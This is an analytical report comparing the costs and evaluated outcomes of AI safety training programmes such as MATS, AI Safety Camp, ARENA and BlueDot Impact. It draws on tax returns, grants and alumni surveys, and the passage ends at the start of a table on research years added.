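MATS also receives computing from AI companies. It valued Anthropic's credits at $35,000 in late 2024, Google's at $100,000 in 2025, and ChatGPT Pro and Codex access from OpenAI at $120,000 in March 2026. It gave no value for research grants from Thinking Machines. Spread over 100 participants, OpenAI's donation would be worth $1,200 each, a tenth of the compute budget per participant for summer 2026. The companies may spend less than these amounts to provide the computing.

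Donors fund much more computing and other research spending with cash. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* records $660,000 for the winter 2024–25 cohort's research expenses, or $6,600 for each of 100 participants. If most of that was for computing, the compute limits MATS advertises may well exceed what participants use.

### The 2024 tax return

Siviq, a website that republishes data from charities' tax returns, lists MATS's 2024 revenue as $6,308,393 and its expenses as $2,926,442. Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC* gives the same totals, rounded to $6.3 million and $2.9 million. The revenue is $60,000 higher than the cash donations MATS lists, but others still owed MATS $60,000 at the end of the year, so the tax data and the donation list agree almost to the dollar.

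MATS spent less than half of what it received. Donors had restricted $2,943,308 of the remaining money to particular uses, probably including the winter 2024–25 cohort, because Open Philanthropy's $3.4 million grant in June 2024 was for both that cohort and the summer one. MATS had $438,643 in unrestricted money, enough for less than two months at its 2024 rate of spending.

| Expense in 2024 | Amount | Share |
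|---|---|---|
| Salaries, benefits and payroll taxes | $1,284,514 | 44% |
| Programme-specific expenses | $1,001,411 | 34% |
| Outside services, excluding legal and accounting | $234,972 | 8% |
| Travel | $129,988 | 4% |
| Rent and related costs | $116,474 | 4% |
| Everything else | $159,083 | 5% |

The rent is too low to include housing for a whole cohort in Berkeley, so MATS probably counted housing as a programme-specific expense. Staff were its largest expense, but its highest quote from around 2024 explicitly excluded staff time. The return lists 27 employees, but their wages averaged only about $40,000, which suggests many worked part-time or for part of the year.

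Two large costs are missing from the quoted figures. The first is stipends, which AI Safety Support paid. Open Philanthropy gave that organisation $732,631 for the winter 2023–24 cohort, or about $11,600 for each of the 63 participants, close to the $12,000 stipend. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records another $2,381,609 for the next two cohorts.

The second is BERI's spending on MATS before and during the handover. The directors' salaries suggest when the handover happened. BERI paid Kidd $149,845 in 2023, according to Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, and MATS paid him $123,879 in 2024. Cause IQ lists $137,700 from BERI in 2023 for his co-director, Christian Smith, who received $112,551 from MATS the next year. For both, the MATS figure is about 82% of the BERI figure. If their salaries did not change, MATS paid them for about ten months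 of 2024 and BERI probably paid them for the other two. In that case, BERI was paying staff during much of the winter cohort, which finished before the extension began on 1 April.

The next table adds these costs to MATS's own expenses. It counts the part of BERI's grant that BERI did not pass on in 2024 as programme spending, and assigns half of the later stipend grant to summer 2024.

| Spending on the winter 2023–24 and summer 2024 cohorts | Amount |
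|---|---|
| MATS's expenses in 2024 | $2,926,442 |
| BERI's grant, less transfers to MATS in 2024 | $1,141,368 |
| Stipend grant, winter 2023–24 | $732,631 |
| Half of the later stipend grant | $1,190,805 |
| Total | $5,991,246 |

The number of participants in summer 2024 has to be estimated. At $12,000 each, the later stipend grant would have paid for 198 people, or about 100 in each cohort. Adding 100 summer participants to the 63 from winter gives 163, at an average cost of about $36,800. If the summer cohort was no larger than the winter one, the average rises to about $47,500. BERI sent MATS another $450,000 in March 2025. If this was left over from the same grant, both averages fall by roughly $3,000.

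These averages also include part of the extension. The return divides programme spending into $1,191,653 for the main programme and $1,024,181 for "general programs and events held for alumni". The second amount probably includes the extension, since its participants have already finished the main programme. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 36 people took part in the extension from April to July 2024, in London, in Berkeley and remotely.

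The main-programme spending comes to about $11,900 for each of 100 summer participants. Adding the $12,000 stipend gives $23,900, close to the $24,400 that MATS quoted, so the quote may have been a fair estimate of the main programme's direct costs. However, the headcount is an estimate, and with 63 participants the total would be $30,900. The higher average comes partly from the extension and from $710,608 of management costs, neither of which rises much when one more person joins the main programme.

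Returns from other years are less useful. For 2023, MATS filed only a short notice for small charities, and its costs were part of BERI's accounts. MATS has since set up a British company, and if that company files separate accounts, the American return may no longer cover everything MATS spends.

### The two-year grant

In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded MATS about $23.6 million over two years, and MATS received half of it that July. If MATS takes 100 participants twice a year, the grant comes to about $59,000 for each of 400 places. That is about $18,000 more than the $40,800 Kidd quoted for an extra place in 2026.

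Several expenses could account for the difference. The staff costs in the table are an estimate based on the 2024 return, adjusted from ten months to a full year. The figure for extensions is the $2,321,550 in Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*, which was for project extensions after the winter 2024–25 cohort. The reserve is an assumption.

| Possible use | Over two years | Per place |
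|---|---|---|
| Staff, at the 2024 rate | $3.1 million | $7,800 |
| Extensions for four cohorts | $9.3 million | $23,200 |
| Reserve of three months' spending | $3.0 million | $7,400 |
| Total | $15.4 million | $38,400 |

These uses add up to more than twice the difference, so the grant can't pay for all of them as well as 400 places at $40,800. Extensions alone would use up the difference, and they can cost far more per person than the average in the table. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* records $709,567 in October 2024 for up to 10 mentors and participants to continue their research. If ten people took part and spent the full amount, the extension cost about $71,000 per person.

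Another possible explanation is that MATS is growing from two cohorts a year to three. If the grant paid for three cohorts of 100 in both years, it would cover 600 places at about $39,400 each, slightly less than Kidd's quote. However, in late 2025 Kidd was still asking donors to help pay for a third cohort, so Coefficient Giving had probably not funded all of that growth.

The true cost could also be higher than $59,000. MATS received $9.1 million in 2025 besides the July payment. If some of that money helped pay for the same places, the two-year grant covered only part of their cost.

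The $59,000 is therefore a funder's commitment divided by an assumed number of places, not what MATS spent. The 2025 tax return will show how much of the July payment MATS spent in its first few months. That return will arrive in November 2026 if it takes as long as BERI's 2023 return, which the tax authority received in November 2024.

### Offices with their own grants

None of these records covers everything that others contribute, such as office space. Open Philanthropy gave LISA, the shared London office where ARENA, LASR Labs and Pivotal run their programmes, £563,600 (about $739,000) in an earlier grant and $1,647,005 in 2025.

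Open Philanthropy doesn't state how many desks the 2025 grant supports. If LISA has, for example, 100 desks in use and spends the grant in a year, the subsidy is about $16,500 per desk, or $317 a week. That would be about $1,580 for five weeks at ARENA and $4,120 for 13 weeks at LASR Labs. Doubling the number of desks would halve both amounts, and they would also be lower if LISA spends some of the money on events or other services.

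MATS has also used donated office space. Open Philanthropy once gave the company Conjecture a grant to provide London office space and operations support for the extension of a cohort that had started in Berkeley. A budget for only the main Berkeley programme would have left out this expense.

### Mentors' time

*Apply to MATS 8.0* lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other employers. If they mentor during working hours, their employers pay much of the cost. Several of these employers hire former participants, so they may also benefit, and some of the mentors' time is closer to a recruitment expense than a donation.

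*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) lists 20 mentors for 63 participants. At the reported average of 30 hours per participant, mentors spent an estimated total of up to 1,890 hours with them, or about nine and a half hours a week per mentor.

BERI paid a machine-learning engineer $170,962 in 2023, about $82 an hour. Researchers at large AI companies can earn much more, so the table also uses an assumed $500,000 a year.

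| Mentor's annual pay | Per hour | Per participant, 30 hours | Cohort of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $170,962 | $82 | $2,470 | $155,000 |
| $500,000 | $240 | $7,210 | $454,000 |

These estimates probably count some hours more than once. One mentor wrote in the comments on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that he had supervised 10 people. Meeting each one separately for three hours a week would have taken 30 hours a week, so he may have met several at once. But the estimates leave out the time mentors spend choosing participants and reading drafts.

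Mentors' pay may also understate what the field gives up when an experienced researcher mentors instead of doing research. More donations can pay for another room and stipend, but they may not be enough to recruit another good mentor. In the same discussion, MATS said that money was not limiting its plans for summer 2024, but that it was having trouble finding mentors in AI governance. It had approached 25 researchers, asked them to tell their networks, and heard from seven further researchers who were interested.

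Cutting mentors' hours would reduce this cost, but it would probably make the programme worse. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 72% of former participants called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. Mentors who provided less value generally had very little time or less experience.

### Lost earnings

Participants' lost earnings depend heavily on what they would otherwise have done. Rocket, Gil and colleagues reported in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that 30% of participants were students. The following estimate assumes that students gave up no income, that everyone else would have earned $100,000 a year, and that all received the $12,000 stipend MATS participants were offered for 10 weeks in 2024.

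Each working participant would have earned about $19,200 in that time. Averaged over the whole cohort, including students, lost earnings are about $13,500 per participant. The $12,000 stipend reduces the net loss to about $1,500 each.

The average combines working participants, who are each $7,200 worse off, with students who had no other job, who are each $12,000 better off. Some students give up paid summer internships, which would raise the cost. If the working participants could have earned the $170,962 that BERI paid its engineer, the average net loss would be about $11,000.

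About one in three alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Donors can attract these people for less money, but the work they would otherwise have done is worth just as much.

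## The formats compared per participant and per hour

A place at MATS costs about 40 times as much as a place at AI Safety Camp, but about 12 times as much per hour, because MATS participants train for more than three times as many hours. These ratios are based on the $40,800 that Kidd quoted for an extra MATS place in 2026 and the $1,010 per participant that AI Safety Camp spent on its tenth edition in 2025. If the camp had spent its full planned budget of $1,900 per participant, MATS would have cost 21 times as much per place and six times as much per hour.

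### Cost per hour of training

The hours in the table below cover everything a programme expects participants to do, including reading and independent research. MATS asks for 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. AI Safety Camp's tenth edition required anyone joining a team to commit to at least 10 hours a week, or about 140 hours in total. BlueDot Impact says its current technical course takes 30 hours.

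The other hours are estimates based on 40-hour weeks at ARENA and eight-hour days at ML4Good and TARA, plus TARA's weekday study. For BlueDot Impact's 2024 courses, the table uses the hours of a similar online course, the *Better Futures Fellowship*, which takes about five hours a week in the discussion phase and 5 to 10 in the project phase.

Costs in other currencies are converted to US dollars at $1.35 to the pound, $1.15 to the euro and A$1.53 to the US dollar, except ARENA's, which uses its funder's conversion from 2025.

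| Programme and year | Cost per participant | In US dollars | What it includes | Length | Hours | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2026 | $40,800 | $40,800 | one extra place, probably without staff | 12 weeks | 480 | $85 |
| MATS, summer 2024 | $24,400 | $24,400 | one extra place, probably without staff | 10 weeks | 400 | $61 |
| ARENA, 2025 grant | £10,070 | $12,350 | staff, travel, housing, meals; no stipend | 5 weeks | 200 (assumed) | $62 |
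| ML4Good, about 2025 | €1,500 | $1,730 | teachers, venue, meals, little travel | 8 to 10 days | 72 (assumed) | $24 |
| TARA, 2025 | A$899 | $590 | teaching assistant, food, computing | 14 Saturdays | 160 (assumed) | $4 |
| TARA, with paid staff and rooms | A$3,490 | $2,280 | the above, two organisers, rent | 14 Saturdays | 160 (assumed) | $14 |
| AI Safety Camp, 2025 | $1,010 | $1,010 | organisers, some stipends | 14 weeks | 140 | $7 |
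| AI Safety Camp, without stipends | $600 | $600 | organisers, small running costs | 14 weeks | 140 | $4 |
| BlueDot Impact, 2024 | £550 | $740 | average across all its courses | 12 weeks | 60 to 80 (assumed) | $9 to $12 |
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 | $540 to $1,180 | $540 to $1,180 | estimated course spending | 6 days or 6 weeks | 30 | $18 to $39 |

A place at ARENA costs less than a third as much as one at MATS, but only about 27% less per hour. ARENA pays for flights and selection however long people stay, and it spreads those costs over five weeks instead of 12. ARENA's figure also includes staff, so the real gap per hour is probably wider.

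BlueDot Impact's courses cost about as much per place as AI Safety Camp, but roughly two and a half to five times as much per hour. BlueDot Impact spends about $6 per participant on facilitators alone for each hour of its technical course, nearly as much as the camp's total hourly cost per participant. At AI Safety Camp, research leads do that work for a small stipend or nothing.

The hours for AI Safety Camp are what participants commit to, and they may work more or less. If they averaged seven hours a week, the camp would cost about $10 an hour instead of $7. Hours vary even more at SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, where participants choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. If SPAR spends the same amount on each participant, an hour costs four times as much for someone who works 5 hours a week as for someone who works 20.

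The $85 figure for MATS will soon be out of date. For winter 2027, MATS pays $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the programme. Adding the $13,800 that the 2026 quote leaves for housing, meals and travel gives $33,000, or $69 an hour, excluding computing. If a participant on a technical track used the full compute limit of $16,000 per four-week month, the cost would rise to $169 an hour.

Extensions raise the cost per participant but lower the cost per hour. About three quarters of MATS participants continue for 6 to 12 months, which adds an average of 780 to 1,560 hours per starting participant. At the 2026 rate, the extra stipends would bring the cost to between $63,300 and $85,800 per starting participant, or between $42 and $50 per hour. These figures exclude housing and computing during the extension, which MATS also now funds.

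### Is AI Safety Camp fifty times cheaper?

Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the best-known comparison of AI Safety Camp and MATS in a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, while the camp was raising money for its tenth edition. He thought the camp had less impact than MATS but was "probably about ~50x cheaper", and therefore clearly worth continuing. He added that he had not researched this.

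The table tests his estimate by dividing several costs for MATS by four costs for the camp.

| MATS cost per participant | Camp's plan, no stipends ($780) | Camp's plan, with stipends ($1,900) | Camp's spending, no stipends ($600) | Camp's spending, with stipends ($1,010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24,400, summer 2024 quote | 31 | 13 | 41 | 24 |
| $35,000, 2025 quote | 45 | 18 | 58 | 35 |
| $40,800, 2026 quote | 52 | 21 | 68 | 40 |
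| $36,800 to $47,500, 2024 average | 47 to 61 | 19 to 25 | 61 to 79 | 36 to 47 |

With the camp's planned budget and the prices quoted for MATS, the ratio reaches 50 only if the camp pays no stipends and MATS costs $40,800, a price Kidd quoted long after Hobbhahn wrote. At MATS's summer 2024 price, the ratio is 31 without stipends and 13 with them.

His estimate seems to hold up better when the comparison uses each programme's total spending. The MATS quotes cover one extra place, while the camp's figures include its organisers' pay. MATS's average cost in 2024 was 36 to 47 times the camp's, even counting the stipends the camp paid. That average includes spending on extensions, so the ratio for the main programme alone would be lower.

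Hobbhahn attended the camp's 2021–22 edition, probably the sixth, which cost somewhere between $67 and $1,890 per participant. MATS calculated a cost of $22,400 per participant for winter 2023–24, about 12 to 330 times as much.

Marginal costs are the better comparison for a donor deciding which programme to fund for one more place. Expanding the camp's eleventh edition from 10 projects to 25 would have cost about $280 per extra participant, so Kidd's quote is about 146 times as high. If each extra participant also received a $1,000 stipend, plus the 9% fee, the ratio would fall to 30. A single ratio for the two programmes is therefore of little use unless readers know what stipends it assumes.

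The gap per hour was much smaller when Hobbhahn wrote. AI Safety Camp asked members of its ninth edition for at least five hours a week, or about 65 hours over 13 weeks. Including organisers' pay, that edition cost an estimated $940 to $1,120 per participant, or $14 to $17 an hour. MATS cost $22,400 for 400 hours, or $56 an hour, which was three to four times as much.

### What accounts for the gap

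The breakdown below compares MATS in summer 2026 with the camp's tenth edition. It assumes that MATS participants use their full $12,000 compute budget and that the $40,800 quote includes their stipends. Because the quote probably excludes most staff costs, the breakdown adds $7,800 for staff, estimated from MATS's 2024 tax return.

| Item | MATS | AI Safety Camp | Difference | Share of the gap |
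|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $15,000 | $406 | $14,594 | 31% |
| Housing, meals, travel and other direct costs | $13,800 | $0 | $13,800 | 29% |
| Compute, software and team expenses | $12,000 | $16 | $11,984 | 25% |
| Staff | $7,800 | $588 | $7,212 | 15% |
| Total | $48,600 | $1,010 | $47,590 | 100% |

Stipends and the costs of bringing people to Berkeley or London make up about 60% of the gap. Most of that money lets participants live in an expensive city without another job. Compute is the least certain item. If MATS participants used half their compute budget, the quoted total would stay the same, but $6,000 more of it would be for housing and other direct costs.

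The difference in hours accounts for less of the dollar gap between AI Safety Camp and MATS than the ratios suggest. If AI Safety Camp ran for 480 hours at its current cost per hour, a place would cost about $3,460, which is $2,450 more than now. That increase is about 5% of the gap. The other 95% comes from MATS's higher spending per hour.

The camp would also have much of that spending if it paid participants for their time. MATS's summer 2026 stipend works out to $31.25 an hour. Paying every camp participant that rate for 140 hours would cost $4,375 each and raise the camp's cost from $7 to about $36 an hour. MATS, at $101 an hour including staff, would then cost less than three times as much per hour as the camp.

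One estimate of the full cost replaces both programmes' stipends with the value of participants' time, at $20 an hour for everyone. MATS then costs about $43,200 per participant and the camp about $3,400, a ratio of 13. Per hour, MATS costs $90 and the camp $24, a ratio of under four. MATS participants could probably earn more than $20 an hour on average, which would widen the gap again.

MATS also uses far more staff time per participant than the camp. Around 2023, MATS had one full-time employee for about every 15 participants a year. The camp spent $110,000 on organisers for its tenth edition, which would pay for about 16 months of full-time work at its standard rate, or one year of full-time work for about every 140 participants.

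The camp's participants therefore get less individual help than MATS participants do from their research managers. AI Safety Camp said in a discussion of its appeal for the eleventh edition that organisers spend more than half their time on general communication and logistics. If that was also true of the tenth edition, less than $300 per participant paid for help with the research.

### Mentored research and group discussion

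Cost per hour counts all training hours as equal, but an hour of research under a mentor teaches different things from an hour of group discussion. In a facilitated course, a group works through material that somebody else has chosen and explained. Participants learn the field's main arguments and practise questioning them, and the same lesson works for thousands of people. A research participant has to choose an unanswered question, run experiments that may fail, and decide whether to continue. The most useful advice depends on the details of that project, so it is hard to standardise.

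Mentors aren't present for most of those hours. The weekly hour that MATS promises is 2.5% of a participant's time, while 12 of the 30 hours on BlueDot Impact's technical course are live discussions with a facilitator. Research participants test their mentor's advice between meetings, and probably do much of their learning then. Comparing the programs by supervised time alone would leave out that learning and make the online course look far better value than MATS.

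A mentor's time also costs more per participant than a facilitator's. At $250 a session, a BlueDot Impact facilitator costs roughly $16 per participant for each hour of discussion. At the salaries assumed earlier, an hour alone with a MATS mentor is worth $82 to $240, and MATS's figure of $85 an hour includes little of that.

LASR Labs falls in between. It spreads the cost of a supervisor's time across a team, but participants have less freedom to follow their own ideas. Its winter 2027 stipend is about $39 an hour, almost the same as MATS's $40, so any saving has to come from other costs.

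Research hours can also produce work that is useful to other people. In a reply to *What would your organisation do with extra funding?* (2025), MATS counted more than 120 papers by its 446 alumni. If some of those papers were worth funding in their own right, part of the $85 an hour pays for research, and the training alone costs less. A reading course produces no comparable output, so its full cost is for training.

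AI Safety Camp also offers research hours, but usually without an established mentor. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors argued that a research lead has an easier task than a mentor, because the lead only has to plan and complete one project. The camp requires leads to work on the project themselves, which she thought largely made up for their inexperience. Hobbhahn expected the camp's projects to be lower in quality than those at MATS, but noted that its participants were more junior.

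Spreading the work over 14 weeks probably makes each hour less productive, since people have to return to an experiment after days on other things. AI Safety Camp lets people join only one team because those who joined more than one usually ran out of time and dropped a project. But people who can't leave a job or a degree may be unable to spend 480 hours in Berkeley, whatever the price.

Sam Holton, who evaluated the camp for Arb Research, objected to direct cost comparisons for a related reason. Holton generally saw MATS as a next step for many of the camp's participants, which makes the programmes complements rather than substitutes. Putting one person through BlueDot Impact's technical course, then the camp, ARENA and MATS would cost donors about $55,000 for 850 hours, counting the course at about $710 and the rest at the table's prices. MATS would account for three quarters of the money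 and a little over half the hours. Cutting the two online programmes would save only about $1,700, and might leave MATS with fewer applicants who already knew they wanted to do research.

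## Outcome surveys and the cost of producing a researcher

Cheap programmes probably add researchers to the field for less money than MATS does, but no programme appears to have measured how many of its alumni would have become researchers without it. AI Safety Camp's organisers put their cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. BlueDot Impact's data on its 2022 course imply a cost of about £7,500 ($10,200). An extra place at MATS costs $40,800, so MATS could not match either figure even if every participant became a researcher because of it. MATS is better value only if its alumni do more valuable research, stay in the field longer or start much sooner.

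### What programmes report about their alumni

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked what 17 programmes publish about their results. She specialises in evaluation and has no stake in any of the programmes. None of the programmes had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. None had said before a cohort started how it would measure success.

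| Programme | Outcome | Result | How the programme knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | works on AI safety | 80% | not stated |
| ARENA, autumn 2024 | full-time AI safety role by the last day | 4 of 33 (12%) | exit survey |
| ARENA, spring 2025 | offer of full-time technical safety work | 8 of 28 (29%) | exit survey |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | confirmed full-time AI safety role | 6 of 26 (23%) | exit survey |
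| TARA, 2025 | fellowship or AI safety role within a year | 9 of 15 (60%) | follow-up of some graduates |
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 | roughly full-time AI safety work two years later | 123 of 342 (36%) | online profiles and a survey |

These percentages can't rank the programmes. Some MATS alumni have had years to find work, while ARENA asks its participants on their last day.

Kidd gave the 80% figure for MATS and added that 10% of the same alumni had founded AI safety organisations or teams. MATS also gave 80% in its summer 2026 announcement, but that figure was for alumni in general and for work in "AI safety/security", which may include more kinds of job. Neither statement includes the number of people MATS traced.

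Thomas-Walters wrote that 46% of alumni responded to an earlier MATS survey. In reply, Kidd quoted the survey's finding that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If every respondent answered that question, those people were 36% of all alumni, and the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how the other alumni would have answered. Thomas-Walters also objected to combining "possibly" and "probably", since "possibly" is a weak claim.

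Participants who have jobs at the end of a programme may not have got them because of it. Four participants in ARENA's fourth round had full-time roles by the last day, and ARENA reported that another 24 were applying or planning to. Dividing that round's grant by four gives about £61,500 per role, which would fall to £15,400 if half of the 24 later succeeded. But a reader asked ARENA how four people had completed hiring processes within four weeks, and what would have happened without the bootcamp.

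Later rounds suggest that such people may often have had their jobs before the bootcamp. ARENA acknowledged that most of the eight people with offers in the fifth round already held them when they arrived. They came because the material would help them do the work. In the eighth round, all six confirmed roles predated the bootcamp. ARENA did not get these people their jobs, though it may have made them better at the work.

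Another six participants in the eighth round were going through hiring processes, and ARENA traced two of those processes directly to the bootcamp or its shared office. If both people were hired, and ARENA spent about £10,000 on each of the 27 who started, the round cost about £135,000 for each job that can plausibly be credited to it so far. That figure will fall if others find work later, so a survey a year after the bootcamp would be far more informative than one on the last day.

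TARA did wait a year before surveying its graduates. If its "2025 graduates" were the 19 people who finished the first cohort, outcomes are missing for four of them, and the share with a fellowship or role is between 47% and 68%. TARA's reported spending comes to A$2,100 for each of the nine people known to have one. With paid staff and hired rooms, it would be A$8,140, or about US$5,300.

Some of those nine went on to a fellowship, which is more training. Shortly after the course ended, TARA reported that three participants had obtained part-time AI safety roles directly because of their course projects, which is much stronger evidence that the course helped. Again including paid staff and rooms, the course cost A$24,400, or about US$16,000, for each of those three.

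### The best data: BlueDot Impact's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* avoids some of these problems because BlueDot looked up every participant online as well as sending a survey, so the results did not depend on who chose to reply. BlueDot had offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of about £440 per student. Of those 342, 18 worked on AI safety at the start and 123 did two years later.

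BlueDot Impact then checked the application forms of the 105 newcomers and found that 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans, and BlueDot Impact believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

| People counted | Number | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | £1,220 |
| Those who entered the field after the course began | 105 | £1,430 |
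| Those with no earlier plan to enter it | 20 | £7,520 |

The last row comes closest to a cost per counterfactual researcher, meaning someone who does AI safety research and would not have done so without the programme. Its figure is six times that in the first row. If "most" of the 20 means 15, the cost rises to about £10,000.

Some of the 20 might also have changed their plans without the course. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the course and the follow-up, and drew much attention to AI. BlueDot Impact could test this by checking how many of the 108 applicants who received no offer now work in the field. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, doubted in 2024 that people running a course could ever tell which of their students' later steps it had caused, because people sign up when they are already interested. Thomas-Walters quotes him to support her own argument.

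The calculation may also understate the course's value, because it leaves out any benefit to the 85 people who already wanted to enter the field. BlueDot Impact says the course helped them find good roles sooner. If it brought each of them into the field three months earlier, it added about 21 years of work in total.

BlueDot Impact now tells applicants that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of a course. This claim is much harder to use because Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role, no number of graduates and no method. At today's estimated $540 to $1,180 per place, a 25% rate would mean a cost of $2,200 to $4,700 per role if everyone finished.

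### How AI Safety Camp reaches $12,000 to $30,000

AI Safety Camp took its cost per researcher from Arb Research's assessment, and the organisers later set out the calculation. It assumes that the camp spends $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants, and that 5% to 10% of them become researchers.

| Annual spending | Cost per researcher at 5% | Cost per researcher at 10% |
|---|---|---|
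| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The range the organisers quote leaves out the best and worst cases because it pairs the small budget with the low success rate and the large budget with the high one. That pairing makes sense if more money produces more researchers, but more than half of the large budget would go on stipends, which may have little effect on who becomes a researcher. If either budget could lead to either success rate, the range is $6,000 to $60,000 per researcher.

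Spending estimates have since become more reliable. The tenth edition cost $1,010 per participant, or $10,100 to $20,200 per researcher at the same success rates. Counting participants' unpaid time at $20 an hour raises that to between $34,000 and $68,000.

The success rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Arb Research warned, in a passage Thomas-Walters quotes, that people who became researchers after the camp "may not have needed AISC" to do so, because the camp attracts people who already care about AI safety. If half of them would have become researchers anyway, the organisers' range doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000.

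AI Safety Camp paid for the assessment, which is a reason for some caution. Arb Research gave the work mainly to Holton because he had no ties to the camp, although one of his colleagues had taken part in early editions. Thomas-Walters found that AI Safety Camp was the only one of the 17 programmes to commission an external assessment and publish it in full, including the least flattering estimate.

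Kidd thought the camp had done so because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. He also said that Coefficient Giving had made several detailed evaluations of MATS. These are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether they deal with the counterfactual any better. ML4Good published an assessment after reading the audit, and says the assessment includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good also says it will try to follow up rejected applicants for its next cohort.

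### What MATS would have to achieve

Dividing the cost of a MATS place by the target cost per researcher gives the share of participants who must be people who would not be researchers without the program. At $40,800 a place, a target of $60,000 per researcher requires a share of 68% ($40,800 ÷ $60,000). A target below $40,800 is impossible because the share would have to exceed 100%.

| Measure of MATS's cost | Per participant | Share needed for $30,000 | For $60,000 | For $100,000 |
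|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra place, 2026 | $40,800 | impossible | 68% | 41% |
| Estimated average, 2024 | $36,800 to $47,500 | impossible | 61% to 79% | 37% to 48% |
| Extra place with average extension stipend, 2026 | $63,300 to $85,800 | impossible | impossible | 63% to 86% |

MATS would therefore struggle to reach even the camp's worst estimate. If 80% of alumni work on AI safety, a share of 68% would mean that 17 of every 20 of them would not be in the field without MATS. Kidd does not claim this. He told Thomas-Walters that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that this is why it picks the strongest applicants.

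Thomas-Walters reports that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She saw this as a warning, arguing that people that keen are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but keenness alone doesn't get anyone an experienced mentor, and some of them might have spent a year or more looking for one.

A participant's job at a safety organisation adds to the field only if the person would not have found such a job without the programme and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. As an illustration, suppose that each condition holds half the time, independently, and that 80% of MATS participants end up in the field. The programme then adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of its participants to the field, at a cost of $204,000 per person added.

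The second condition may be hard to meet now. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 and thinks the field is shorter of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers than of graduates. If many good graduates compete for each junior job, placing one of them mostly displaces another. This displacement affects graduates of every format, so it also raises the camp's cost per added researcher.

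Founders are an exception, because they create jobs. Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, also founded by alumni, thought that something like its research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later. At $40,800 a place and a 10% founding rate, MATS spends $408,000 for each founder. That may be a good price for an organisation like Apollo Research, and the same money also trains nine other participants on average.

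One reader's estimate that MATS costs $600,000 to $1.5 million per researcher is probably too high. Hobbhahn had called the camp about 50 times cheaper, so the reader multiplied the camp's cost per researcher by 50. But Hobbhahn probably meant the cost per participant. At $40,800 a place, the reader's estimate would mean that only 3% to 7% of MATS participants become researchers because of the program, no better than the camp's rate.

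### Testing the counterfactual with rejected applicants

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who only just got into a programme with people who only just missed. If the selection process can't reliably tell the two groups apart, any large difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme. This is a regression discontinuity design, which researchers have used to study grants for young scientists and training for start-up companies. Her main outcome is full-time AI safety work 18 months after the admissions decision, which an evaluator can often check on LinkedIn without a survey.

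Some evidence suggests that rankings near the cutoff are unreliable. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who assessed 60 junior researchers at an early stage and again later. The two who did best had initial ratings of "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The study would be cheap. Programmes already have the scores and contact details, although they would need a legal basis for using them this way. One commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to report what they are doing now. For 100 people, that would be $5,000, about an eighth of the cost of one MATS place.

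Sample size is a bigger problem. Suppose 80% of participants and 60% of near misses were working in the field after 18 months. A simple comparison would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so one or two MATS cohorts might be enough. If the true shares were 50% and 40%, the comparison would need about 385 people in each group. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time, so it would have to pool its data with other programmes.

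Applicants whom MATS narrowly rejects may also go on to Astra or LASR Labs. The study would then measure the advantage of MATS over the next-best programme rather than over no training. That comparison is still useful to a donor choosing between programmes, but it would understate how effective the fellowships are as a group.

Another commenter, who has selected participants for ML4Good, objected that the people near the cutoff matter least. In a group of 15, he expected the best three to have more impact than the other 12 combined. At €1,500 a place, that group costs €22,500, or €7,500 for each of the three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make more difference to those near the cutoff. A funder could use her design to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the programme should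 exist.

Other readers wanted MATS to choose one cohort partly by lottery, but Kidd was reluctant. He said that mentors are volunteers who pick their own participants, and that weaker matches would waste the time of people who are very hard to replace. He also said the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long wait when advanced AI may be only years away. As Thomas-Walters noted, MATS could still study past applicants, since that wouldn't change how mentors choose.

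### Allowing for years and quality

Counting researchers gives the same weight to someone who leaves after a year as to someone who stays for ten. It also misses the benefit of speeding up people who would have become researchers anyway, which is what MATS says it mainly does. Counting the years of research a programme adds deals with both problems. Some evaluators also weight each year by its quality and call the result quality-adjusted research years.

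The shares and years below are assumptions. The costs per participant are $1,010 for the camp and $40,800 for MATS.

| Programme and assumption | Research years added per participant | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
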